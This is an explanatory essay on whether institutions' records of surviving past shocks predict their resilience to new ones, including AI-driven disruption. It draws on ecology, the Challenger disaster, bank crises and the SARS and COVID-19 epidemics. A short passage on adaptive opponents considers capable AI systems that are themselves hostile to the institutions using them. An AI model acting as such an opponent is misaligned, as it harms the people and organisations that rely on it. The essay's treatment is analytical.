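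An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the Black Death as an older precedent for rapid change. The plague killed 30% to 50% of England's population and ended the assumption that labour was plentiful and tied to the land. The authorities quickly tried to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs, through the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but enforcement failed, wages rose and serfdom crumbled. The English crown survived, so how good the country's record of survival looks depends on whether one counts the monarchy or serfdom.

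The episode shows that a quick response can fail if it only tries to restore conditions that no longer exist. But the plague made workers scarce, which gave the survivors more bargaining power, whereas AI would do the opposite by making labour abundant. Serfdom also took generations to disappear, while institutions might have only months to adapt if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

### Many institutions failing at once

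When one bank or hospital fails, others can usually take on its customers or patients, unless they have all failed for the same reason. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall warning in January 2024 about how much of daily life depended on a handful of cloud computing companies. Several large outages have since demonstrated the risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from another kind of shared supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day.

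Shared dependence can also make a record look better than it should. As an invented example, suppose that 20 water utilities each use an AI control system with a 2% chance of serious failure each year. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that none of them fails in ten years is less than 2%. If all the utilities use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, that chance is 82%. A decade without serious failures could therefore be a sign of shared dependence. Each utility's own risk is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no neighbouring utility can help.

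The outages suggest how widely such a failure could spread, but it would be harder to detect than they were. A crashed computer is obvious, and engineers know what a working one looks like. If banks relied on one model that had begun to misjudge a certain kind of borrower, their systems would keep running, and each bank might take the others' similar decisions as confirmation that its own were sound. However, institutions that adapt a model in different ways, or keep a second supplier, may not share all of its faults.

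### Opponents that adapt

An attacker, unlike a flood, studies the defences beforehand and will avoid those that worked last time. Laplace's rule assumes blind draws, so a long run of defeated attacks is weaker evidence of safety when an opponent chooses what to try next.

Computer security is the obvious precedent. Pendleton and colleagues note that American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The attackers also learned and adapted, yet the power mostly stayed on. This is evidence that institutions can cope with intelligent opponents, at least while skilled attackers are scarce and most of them want money.

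The AI Futures Project thinks past resilience doesn't extend to highly capable AI systems that are themselves hostile. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password and some care with email will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. Ordinary computer security can assume that attackers have limited resources, that the law will continue to protect the victim's rights, and that the defender's own tools, such as spam filters, won't be used against the defender.

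Espionage is a closer precedent, because an intelligence agency can't assume that its own officers aren't working for someone else. Banks and water companies also have some experience with dishonest employees, but a human spy, unlike an AI system, works at human speed and can't be copied thousands of times. The precedent's relevance also depends on whether AI systems will act as opponents at all. If they don't, the opponents are people with better tools, and the record of computer security covers much more of the problem.

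### An old record and a changed institution

Even if future shocks resembled past ones, the institution facing them might have changed. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications in the United States. AI also depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in AI or in these systems can spread to the other. They expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in during an emergency or to reverse course.

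A hypothetical electricity company has come through 30 years of storms because experienced operators could override its automatic controls and restart the network by hand. It then introduces an AI system and, over the next several years, does not replace operators who retire. The company still has the same name and power lines, and its record is even longer. But if a storm disables the AI system, the operators who dealt with the earlier storms will no longer be there.

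A company's results may hide this loss for some time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes two processes in organisations that replace staff with AI. One is "masking", in which plausible AI output makes managers think they have replaced a human capability, and the other is "erosion", in which the people and habits that sustained that capability slowly disappear. Good performance in calm years can therefore encourage cuts that will hurt the company in a crisis.

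A change weakens an institution's record as evidence of robustness only if it removes something that earlier survival depended on without replacing it with something as good. A bank's record still counts, for example, even though the bank no longer keeps its accounts on paper. AI could also improve on what it replaces, for instance by finding faults in equipment sooner than people do. Pendleton and colleagues think that infrastructure could still come out of the transition stronger, but only if its owners and the government act before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. They also point out that the stakes vary with the institution. A failed AI model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a water system could cut off the water supply.

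## The view that success against past shocks can leave an institution fragile

The electricity company that let its operators retire became fragile because it changed how it worked. Some ecologists, engineers and sociologists think an institution can also become fragile by getting better at what it already does. Its staff fit its defences to familiar shocks, more people come to depend on it, and managers cut reserves that seem unnecessary. If this is right, a long run of success can sometimes be a sign that an institution has become fragile.

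### Steady catches from a collapsing fishery

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist Holling separated two abilities that people tend to treat as one. He called the ability to return to normal after a disturbance "stability". A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He used "resilience" only for the ability to absorb disturbance and persist. Later definitions, such as that of Bengio and colleagues, include both in resilience, but Holling argued that a system can have one without the other.

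A ball in a bowl shows how this can happen. If the bowl has steep sides but a low rim, the ball returns quickly after a small push, but a slightly harder push sends it out for good. Someone who has seen only small pushes can judge how steep the sides are but not how high the rim is.

Numbers of the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests, are very unstable in Holling's sense. The insect is usually rare, but it has broken out six times since the early 1700s, killing much of the mature balsam fir each time. The outbreaks also maintain the forest's present mix of trees, because without them the fir would crowd out the spruce and birch.

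Lake Michigan's lake trout were the opposite. Catches stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built a canal. There were still very few lampreys, but heavy fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss. Holling thinks that if the lamprey hadn't arrived, something else would have caused the collapse.

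In 1940, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a collapse the following year at about 2%, and the four good years after that would have lowered the estimate further. The age of the fish might have been a better guide, since heavy fishing tends to leave a younger population that is more prone to collapse.

Holling admits that his examples are a biased sample, because he was looking for collapses and would not have noticed a fishery that stayed steady for a century. The trout case shows that a steady record can hide growing fragility, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

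### Specified and general resilience

An institution's record mostly shows its specified resilience, which is its resilience to known kinds of shock. In a 2010 paper, part of which appears in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, the ecologists Carl Folke, Brian Walker and colleagues link specified resilience to the question "resilience of what, to what?" They warn that increasing specified resilience can reduce general resilience, which also covers completely new shocks. For example, Europe improved its air travel for decades and paid less attention to international travel by land and water. When an Icelandic volcano spread ash across the continent in 2010, passenger jets couldn't fly and the alternatives were poor.

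One defence can also weaken another. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) describes the seawalls on Japan's coast, which engineers had designed for waves of up to 5.7 metres. In 2011 an earthquake sent a 14-metre tsunami over the walls and shut down the backup generators at nuclear power stations. Planners had chosen where to put the generators on the assumption that the walls would hold. Every smaller wave that the walls stopped would have seemed to confirm that assumption.

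Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that support general resilience, including reserves, diversity, trust, and barriers that keep a shock from spreading. They can't turn the list into specific steps, because nobody knows which shock to prepare for. This makes general resilience harder to justify in any budget than protection against a known shock. For example, a manager can show that a higher wall would have stopped last year's flood, but has no similar evidence for keeping a spare team of engineers.

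### A forest tuned to its own history

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use an imaginary forest to show how good design can create fragility. The forest is a 32-by-32 grid in which each square either has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if that square has a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark.

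If trees grow at random, the yield rises as the forest gets denser, until most of the trees join into a single mass that one spark can burn. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land, perhaps from past fires, can get a much higher yield, above 0.9, by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks.

Such a forest has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare, so the usual sparks do little damage. But a single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through, and if sparks begin to land in new places, they will land in the largest unbroken stands of trees.

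Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches between firebreaks should be. Let p be how likely sparks are at some spot and s the size of the patch around it. The expected loss to fire there is p × s. Small patches need more firebreaks, which take up land, and this cost is proportional to 1/√s. The forester therefore minimises

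p × s + 2c/√s

where c depends on how much land a firebreak uses. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = (c/p)^(2/3)

So where sparks are eight times rarer, patches should be four times as large.

Suppose sparks are eight times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. A forester who follows the formula might have patches of 30 hectares in the west and 120 in the east. A forester who ignored the history of fires could use the same total length of firebreak to make every patch about 53 hectares.

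| Layout | Average area burnt per spark, usual pattern | Average area burnt if the pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past sparks | 40 hectares | 110 hectares |
| Even | 53 hectares | 53 hectares |

As long as sparks keep to the usual pattern, the fitted forest will have the better record, and each further year will make its advantage look more certain. An observer who chose between the two forests by their records would pick the one that does worse after a change. That may still be the right choice, because in this example the fitted layout burns less on average unless the chance of a reversal is above 19%. But the record of past fires doesn't reveal that chance.

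Carlson and Doyle emphasise that their model doesn't realistically represent any specific system, including real forests. But they see the same combination in computer networks, which easily survive the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

Removing some of the fragility may reduce the average yield only slightly. Newman and colleagues modeled a forester who especially dislikes large losses. On a bigger grid, this eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest and lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900. With an even more cautious forester, the yield was 0.888. They conjecture, but didn't test, that such a forest would also be more robust to sparks in new places.

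Dividing control among several people can help too. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the forest among self-interested owners. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks followed the spark pattern less closely. With an intermediate number, the forest was still robust to the usual sparks and not very fragile to new ones. This modestly supports letting hospitals or banks make their own arrangements, as long as those arrangements aren't all the same.

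### A thousand years of irrigation

A successful defence can also lead more people to depend on it. *The Cross-scale Interplay between Social and Biophysical Context* (Nelson, Kintigh and colleagues, 2010) compares farming societies in the deserts of what is now the American Southwest. The Hohokam, who lived where Phoenix now stands, dug more than 500 km of canals, the largest network in North America before Columbus. The canals protected them from erratic local rainfall and, together with food storage and trade, supported irrigated farming for about 1,000 years. By some estimates the population reached 30,000.

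Between 1356 and 1384, when the need for food was at its peak, the river behaved in ways nobody had seen for over 500 years. Two years of very high flow, with low flows before and after, probably damaged the channel and the canal intakes. By the middle of the next century, so few people remained that archaeologists can't detect them.

The Zuni, who farmed to the northeast, relied for centuries on small fields that caught rainwater running off the slopes. Most of their villages lasted less than 20 years before people moved on. Living this way was a lot of work, and the land supported fewer people, but they could leave when conditions changed. Their descendants still live in the region.

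The river may not have been the main cause of the Hohokam decline. Nelson and colleagues date the start of the decline to around 1070, when a regional trading network collapsed and migrants crowded into the valley, and they say only that the extreme flows could have contributed. Archaeologists dispute parts of the story. Still, the canals had allowed a large population to settle in a place it couldn't easily leave.

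Nelson and colleagues connect such cases to a theorem in control engineering that Hendrik Bode published in 1945. Let S(ω) be how strongly a disturbance of frequency ω affects a system. A value below 1 means that the controls dampen the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that they amplify it. For a large class of simple feedback systems,

∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controls dampen a disturbance, so it has to be positive at others. Controls that smooth out yearly fluctuations must amplify fluctuations of some other frequency, possibly those that come once in 50 years. John Anderies, who worked with Nelson on the comparison, has argued along with Marco Janssen and others that robustness always involves such trade-offs, so a society has to choose which weaknesses to accept.

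Nelson and colleagues propose, as "a folk theorem of sorts", that people can move vulnerability around but never eliminate it. This claim is probably too strong for institutions. Bode's theorem covers only what feedback can do with a given system. A town that also builds a second reservoir can reduce its exposure to both short and long droughts, if it is willing to pay.

### Reading luck as safety

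The forester in the model knows the firebreaks' limits, but in real organisations, success can also change what people believe about the risks.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Hot gas was never supposed to damage these seals, but engineers had found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and flew again, until damage that would once have alarmed them became normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She stresses that the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's rules.

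Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized officials for claiming that a seal had a safety factor of three. Gas had eroded the seal by a third of its radius, and tests suggested that it would fail only after losing a full radius. Feynman replied that the seal wasn't designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it.

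On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers overruled them. The participants compared the temperatures of flights with seal damage and found no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. They missed a clear warning in the record of 24 safe returns because they left out the undamaged flights. The commission later found damage on all four flights with seal temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

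Experiments can show how common such reasoning is, which a single disaster can't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission succeeded without trouble. Another read that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because of where the sun happened to be, and a third read that the craft was lost because of the sun's position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the loss, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

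In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm, with a 40% chance that a severe storm would wreck its wheels. About 75% of those who knew that the rover had come through several storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

Some of the people who drove on may have been reasoning well. Three safe trips through storms would be about four times as likely if the risk on each trip were 5% as if it were 40%, so someone who doubted the 40% figure had reason to lower it. The judgments in the spacecraft experiment are harder to excuse, because participants knew that only luck had saved the mission.

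How people describe a near miss also affects what others learn from it. Dillon and Tinsley, in later experiments with Matthew Cronin, found that people became more cautious if the description emphasised how close the disaster had come. The Chinese bank that reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick can be described as resourceful or as having run out of better options. The latter description is less flattering but more likely to get the backup systems improved.

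### Running out of room

Even people who judge risks well may not notice how little spare capacity they have left. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, argues that any crew, hospital ward or organisation can handle only a limited range of demands, and that its survival depends heavily on what happens near the limit. Some can stretch when a surprise pushes them past that limit, an ability Woods calls graceful extensibility. Others are brittle, meaning they perform well up to the limit and then suddenly collapse.

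A system can look normal while it approaches that point. In an example of the kind Woods uses, ice builds up on one wing and the autopilot corrects for the imbalance. The flight feels smooth, so the pilots don't notice that the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct. When it reaches that limit and disengages, the aircraft rolls sharply and the pilots have seconds to respond.

Woods also describes a tendency for organisations to use every improvement to do more work rather than keep some of the gain as spare capacity. This is risky because queues grow increasingly fast as spare capacity shrinks. Suppose applications reach a tax office at random times and staff deal with them one by one. In the simplest standard model, the average number of applications in the office is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the workload as a share of the office's capacity.

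| Usual workload | Usual backlog | Backlog with 5% more applications | Backlog with 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of capacity | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 399 | Grows without limit |

If AI makes applications easier to write and their number rises by a tenth, the third office is the only one that will never catch up. Yet an auditor might well recommend it as a model for the others, because in ordinary years all three offices process all their applications and the third does so with the fewest staff. A real office could respond to the rise by hiring people, simplifying its forms or dealing with urgent cases first, and its ability to do so quickly is what Woods means by graceful extensibility.

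### When stress builds capacity

Repeated stress can also make a system stronger. Holling cites an analysis of 30 years of data on Canada's main forest insects. In regions with extreme climates, insect numbers swung widely, but the populations absorbed extreme conditions well. In milder regions, numbers were steadier, and an unusual season did more harm. Archaeologists have reported a similar pattern in human populations. The trout fit it too, since large lakes protect their fish from most changes in the weather.

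Whether an institution gains or loses capacity from the shocks it survives seems to depend largely on what its people do between them. Two hospitals might get through the same epidemic, one by opening spare wards and the other by exhausting its nurses. Their records would look alike for a while. If the second hospital doesn't replace the nurses who leave, surviving the epidemic will have weakened it. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people often don't recognise the sources of a system's resilience, which can erode unless someone actively maintains them. Spare wards are especially easy to cut after several quiet years, when they look like waste.

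Studying failures helps, particularly the ones that did no harm. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes and close calls to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Airlines can then learn from errors that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. NASA was less successful with its own shuttles. After Challenger, it redesigned the booster joint, and the seals caused no further disaster, but it still treated safe returns as proof of safety. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank during launches, and because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

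The variety of past shocks also matters. Suppose two institutions have each survived 20 shocks, but the first faced only recessions and the second faced eight different kinds of shock. If all shocks are treated alike, Laplace's rule gives each institution a 1 in 22 chance of failing in the next one. But if the next shock is of a new kind, the relevant experience is how often each institution has met a kind of shock for the first time, which is once for the first and eight times for the second. Counting only those occasions, the rule gives the first institution a 1 in 3 chance of failing and the second a 1 in 10 chance. Both estimates are too optimistic if the new shock is much harsher or faster than the earlier kinds were when they were new.

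## Whether coping with one shock predicts coping with a different one

Giving an institution credit for the variety of shocks it has met assumes that how well it coped with one shock helps predict how well it will cope with the next. Testing this requires measuring the same institutions or populations in the same way in at least two crises, which is seldom possible. A study of American banks comes closest to meeting this requirement.

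### The same banks in two crises

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors who had lost money sold other securities to raise cash, and prices fell in many markets at once. Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital in a month. Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, called the turmoil the worst financial crisis in fifty years, but the crisis of 2007–2008 was worse.

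In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) used the two crises to test three hypotheses. The learning hypothesis is that a bank that suffers badly in one crisis changes its behavior and does better in the next. The business-model hypothesis is that a bank suffers because of how it makes money, keeps making money that way, and suffers again. The third hypothesis is that every crisis is unique, so a bank's losses in one don't predict its losses in another.

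The sample was 347 American banks and similar firms that existed both in July 1998 and at the end of 2006. Their share prices fell by an average of 26% between early August 1998 and their lowest points that year. The researchers compared each firm's fall with its return from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost value at a rate of 31% a year.

For every percentage point a bank lost in 1998, it lost an extra 0.66 points a year in the 2007–2008 crisis. A bank that lost 40% in 1998 would typically lose about 13 points a year more in the later crisis than one that lost 20%. This fits the business-model hypothesis and is the opposite of what the learning hypothesis predicts.

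Banks that had done badly in 1998 were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks (7.5%) had failed, meaning they had closed, gone bankrupt, lost their stock market listing or sold themselves at a discount. A 1998 return one standard deviation lower (about 12.5 percentage points) was associated with a failure probability 5 percentage points higher. That is an increase of two thirds, but a bank with such a record still had roughly a seven-in-eight chance of surviving.

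Banks' performance in the two crises was linked, but only loosely. Fifty-one banks were in the worst-performing third both times, compared with about 39 expected by chance if the crises had been unrelated. A bank in the worst third in 1998 had a 44% chance of being there again, compared with 28% for the others, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. The result also depends somewhat on extreme cases. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues used a method that gives outliers less weight, the link was not statistically significant at the usual level for the whole sample, although it held when they excluded investment banks.

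Most of the predictive power came from the banks that did worst in 1998. The worst-performing fifth had returns almost 23 percentage points lower in the later crisis than the best-performing fifth, but the three groups in between did not differ clearly from the best. The link appeared only among the larger half of the banks, even though small banks had lost just as much in 1998.

Banks' returns during the 1998 crisis were a better guide to how they would cope with the 2007–2008 crisis than their returns in calm periods. As a check, Fahlenbrach and colleagues replaced the 1998 crisis with the same weeks of 1997, when little went wrong, and found that returns in those weeks did not predict performance in 2007–2008. Banks that did well in 2006 even tended to do worse in the crisis that followed. Returns in the 1998 crisis also did not predict returns in the good years of 2005 and 2006.

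### Why the banks didn't change

The link was no stronger at the 43% of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006 than at the rest, so the chief executives probably don't explain it. Banks that recovered quickly after 1998 also don't seem to have remembered only the recovery, because the size of a bank's rebound had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for its other characteristics.

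The banks that did badly in both crises shared some practices. In the three years before each crisis, their assets grew much faster than other banks' did. They also had about 30% more leverage and relied more on short-term funding, which lenders could decline to renew within a year. Before the later crisis, this funding made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks. These practices are profitable in a boom, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that keeping them may have been in shareholders' interest even if they raised the risk of failure. But they don't fully explain the link between banks' performance in the two crises. Controlling for fast growth weakened the link by a quarter, and controlling for short-term funding left it unchanged, so something else about these banks also persisted.

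Executives' stories about what they learned in 1998 are a poor guide to whether banks in general learned, because an executive at nearly any bank could tell one. In March 2008, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who had also run it in 1998, said "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman went bankrupt six months later. But an executive at Goldman Sachs, determined since 1998 never to depend on short-term funding again, got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods, and Goldman survived.

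Fahlenbrach and colleagues can't rule out that some banks did learn from 1998. A bank might have moved its money into assets that seemed safer, such as highly rated mortgage securities, but turned out to be worse in 2007. Whether a bank failed to learn or learned the wrong lesson makes little difference to someone predicting how it will do.

### What surviving until 2006 does to the sample

Every bank in the study had survived the 1998 crisis, including Bear Stearns, Countrywide and Washington Mutual, which all failed in the later one. Survival therefore couldn't distinguish the 26 banks that failed from the other 321, but how badly each bank had been hurt in 1998 could help. People who argue from a record of survival usually mention that an institution survived and leave out how badly it was hurt.

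The sample also leaves out banks that disappeared between the two crises, which could bias the result in either direction. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 banks did badly in 1998. Sixty kept their business model and had a 15% chance of failing in 2007–2008, while 40 became more cautious and had a 5% chance. The failure rate among all 100 would be 11%. If half of the unchanged banks failed before 2006, the rate among the remaining banks would be 9.3%, and the study would understate the danger of a bad record. If rivals instead bought half of the cautious banks, the rate would be 12.5%, and the study would overstate it.

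Takeovers are the bigger worry, since Daepp and colleagues found that mergers remove far more companies than bankruptcies do. Mergers also make it unclear what counts as the same bank. When two banks had merged, the study used the formal acquirer's 1998 record, so part of the bank that faced the later crisis had a different history. The results were similar for the 288 banks whose names hadn't changed, which suggests that mergers within the sample did little to distort the results, but this can't show how the missing banks would have performed.

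The two crises were also unusually alike. One began with a foreign government's default and the other with American mortgages, but in both, investors lost money on securities they had thought safe, sold whatever they could, and stopped lending to banks that needed to borrow every few weeks. The study is good evidence that a weakness can persist for nine years and matter again when a new trigger leads to the same kind of strain. If AI-generated rumours set off a run on the banks, losses in past funding crises would be worth checking. They would be much less useful for judging how a bank would cope if an attacker shut down its computers, because the study covers no crisis of that kind.

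The share price is a limited measure, too. It shows what happened to the owners, not whether customers could still get at their money.

### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion from much longer archaeological records: populations that had been through downturns more often withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster. Their paper, *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years.

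Nobody counted these populations at the time, so the team used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. More dates from a period suggest that more people lived there then. The team fitted a steady exponential growth curve to each region's dates and counted a downturn whenever the number of dates fell clearly below the curve.

Let b be the level at the start of a downturn, x its lowest point and e the level at its end. The two measures are

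resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance runs from 0, if the population vanishes, to 1, if it doesn't fall at all. Recovery is 0 if the population stays at its lowest point and 1 if it returns to its starting level. Riris and colleagues call the second measure resilience, using the word only for recovery. A population that fell from 100 to 60 and climbed back to 90 would score 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for recovery.

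The frequency of downturns was the best predictor of both resistance and recovery. It accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in recovery, which is a lot for data this rough. Farming and herding populations had more frequent downturns than foragers. Riris and colleagues take this to mean that food production exposed people to more downturns, and that this repeated exposure made them better at coping.

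However, the study's measure of frequency divides each downturn's place in the region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) by how long that downturn lasted. A region's third downturn scores 50 per thousand years if it lasted 60 years, but 5 if it lasted 600. Populations usually return to their expected level sooner after a shallow downturn than after a deep one, so shallow downturns will tend to be short and score as frequent. This arithmetic could produce some of the link between frequency and resistance even if no population had learned anything. The score also rises with each successive downturn, so anything else that improved over the millennia, such as food storage, would be hard to tell apart from experience.

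The data also have a selection problem. The team left out regions with no reported downturns, which may have had the most robust populations, and a community that died out in its first downturn couldn't contribute a second. If half the communities in a region lose 60% of their people in any drought and the other half lose 20%, the average loss in the first drought is 40%. If the survivors of the weaker communities then move away or join the stronger ones, the average loss in the next drought is 20%, even though no community has become better at dealing with drought.

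Riris accepts this possibility. In the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024), he says that populations probably learned from disturbances, but those that already had suitable technologies and social structures may simply have weathered them better. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between regions, so selection would have to work mainly within a region to produce the result. That is quite possible over thousands of years, and radiocarbon dates can't show whether the people living in a valley after a downturn descended from those who lived there before it.

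The study also provides little evidence on whether experience of one kind of shock helps with another. Riris and colleagues grouped the downturns by cause and found no significant differences between the groups in resistance or recovery. But the causes of 65 of the 154 downturns are unknown, and the frequency score counts all earlier downturns alike, so it doesn't distinguish a population that had been through five droughts from one that had been through five different disasters.

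The time scale is another reason for caution. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86% of downturns ended with the population still below its starting level. A society can recover well by this measure even if several generations live through the downturn.

### SARS and the countries that remembered it

The SARS and COVID-19 epidemics allow a test. SARS spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people. The virus that causes it is closely related to the one that causes COVID-19. If experience helps, the countries that SARS hit should have handled COVID-19 better in 2020.

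People in countries that had recorded SARS infections noticed COVID-19 sooner. In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) looked at Google searches between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no known cases. People in the countries with past SARS infections searched much more for both "SARS" and "coronavirus" than people elsewhere. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for national income, population, trade with China, continent and the few cases already reported, and also when they left out Asia.

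Governments with that experience also acted sooner. Across 142 countries, a rise in COVID-19 cases was more likely to lead a government to close schools and workplaces, cancel public events or restrict travel if SARS had killed people there. From 11 March, the countries with SARS deaths had 59% fewer COVID-19 cases per person than the others on average. But that comparison is not adjusted for other differences between the countries, and Ru and colleagues call it only suggestive.

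In *The potential impact of previous exposure to SARS or MERS on control*, Huang, Teoh and colleagues (2020) did adjust their comparison of outcomes for wealth, democracy and population density, but not for region. They also included Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related disease that appeared in 2012. Across 94 countries, earlier exposure to either disease was associated with about 226 fewer COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people in the first 30 days. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 35 to 416.

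Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, compared up to 99 countries week by week in 2020. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 tended to have fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for 20 other characteristics, including income, temperature, trust in government and hospital beds. They describe this as correlation, not causation. The results look extremely precise partly because the researchers repeated the comparison for 49 weeks. The same countries tended to do well week after week, so these comparisons provide much less evidence than 49 separate tests would.

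They deliberately did not adjust for lockdowns and other policies. This was sensible, because adopting policies quickly is one of the main ways experience could have helped, and adjusting for them would have removed much of the effect they were looking for.

### Separating SARS from East Asia

Geography is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the places that suffered most from SARS are close together and have other things in common. Lin and Meissner (2021), in *Persistent Pandemics*, controlled for region, income, population density, age and Confucian tradition. In their sample of 39 countries and territories, those with more SARS deaths still had slower growth in COVID-19 deaths over the first 60 days.

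But 32 of the 39 had no SARS deaths at all, and Hong Kong's death rate was more than five times that of any other place in the sample. The estimate therefore rests on very few cases. Some of their figures show the difficulty:

| Place | SARS deaths per 100,000 people | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by 1 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Taiwan | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Singapore | 0.8 | 0.5 |
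| Canada | 0.1 | 25 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 0 | 1.3 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0.5 |
| United States | 0 | 63 |

Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore did very well, but so did Japan and New Zealand, where SARS had killed nobody. South Korea only partly belongs in the group without experience, because a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015 and led the government to make emergency approval of new tests easier. Canada, the only place outside Asia with a substantial number of SARS deaths, did better than the United States but much worse than Japan. Experience was clearly not necessary for a good result, and Canada's record suggests it wasn't sufficient either.

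Immunity can't explain much of the pattern. Only about 8,100 people in the world are known to have caught SARS, far too few to have protected whole populations. Past infection may give individuals some protection. *Potential Cross-Reactive Immunity to COVID-19 Infection in Individuals With Laboratory-Confirmed MERS-CoV Infection* reports that 24% of a group of Saudis who had had MERS caught COVID-19 by November 2020, versus 31% of a comparison group. However, the MERS group was about four times as likely to be hospitalized with COVID-19. Perhaps they were less healthy to begin with, or MERS had damaged their lungs.

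Skills also carried over, though the measured difference is small. At a Saudi hospital that had treated MERS patients, staff who had dealt with confirmed or suspected cases scored 13.2 on a test of COVID-19 knowledge, compared with 12.6 for their colleagues, and reported slightly better hygiene, according to *Knowledge, attitudes and practices of healthcare workers during the early COVID-19 pandemic*.

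The evidence that experience with SARS made people and governments react faster is fairly good, because the searches came before the epidemic had reached most of the countries and the pattern held outside Asia. The evidence that this experience saved lives is weaker, because only a few places suffered badly from SARS, and most of them are in a region where even places without that experience did well. It is still plausible that it saved lives, since speed matters a great deal when cases are doubling every few days.

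### When an earlier shock didn't help

Lin and Meissner found the opposite for an older pandemic. Countries that lost more people to influenza in 1918–1920 tended to have faster growth in COVID-19 deaths. The same was true of 46 American cities in the first four weeks of each pandemic, after allowing for population density and age.

One explanation, similar to the business-model hypothesis, is that some places remained bad at public health. Another is that the 1918 pandemic did lasting damage, for example by reducing people's trust in one another, an effect other researchers have found. To separate the two, Lin and Meissner used the army camps of the First World War, where influenza spread early. Cities near badly infected camps had worse outbreaks for reasons that had little to do with their own health departments, and these cities also did worse in 2020. This suggests lasting damage. But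 the worst-infected camps tended to be in the South and East, and COVID-19 hit New York and New Jersey hardest in its first months, so geography could explain some of the result.

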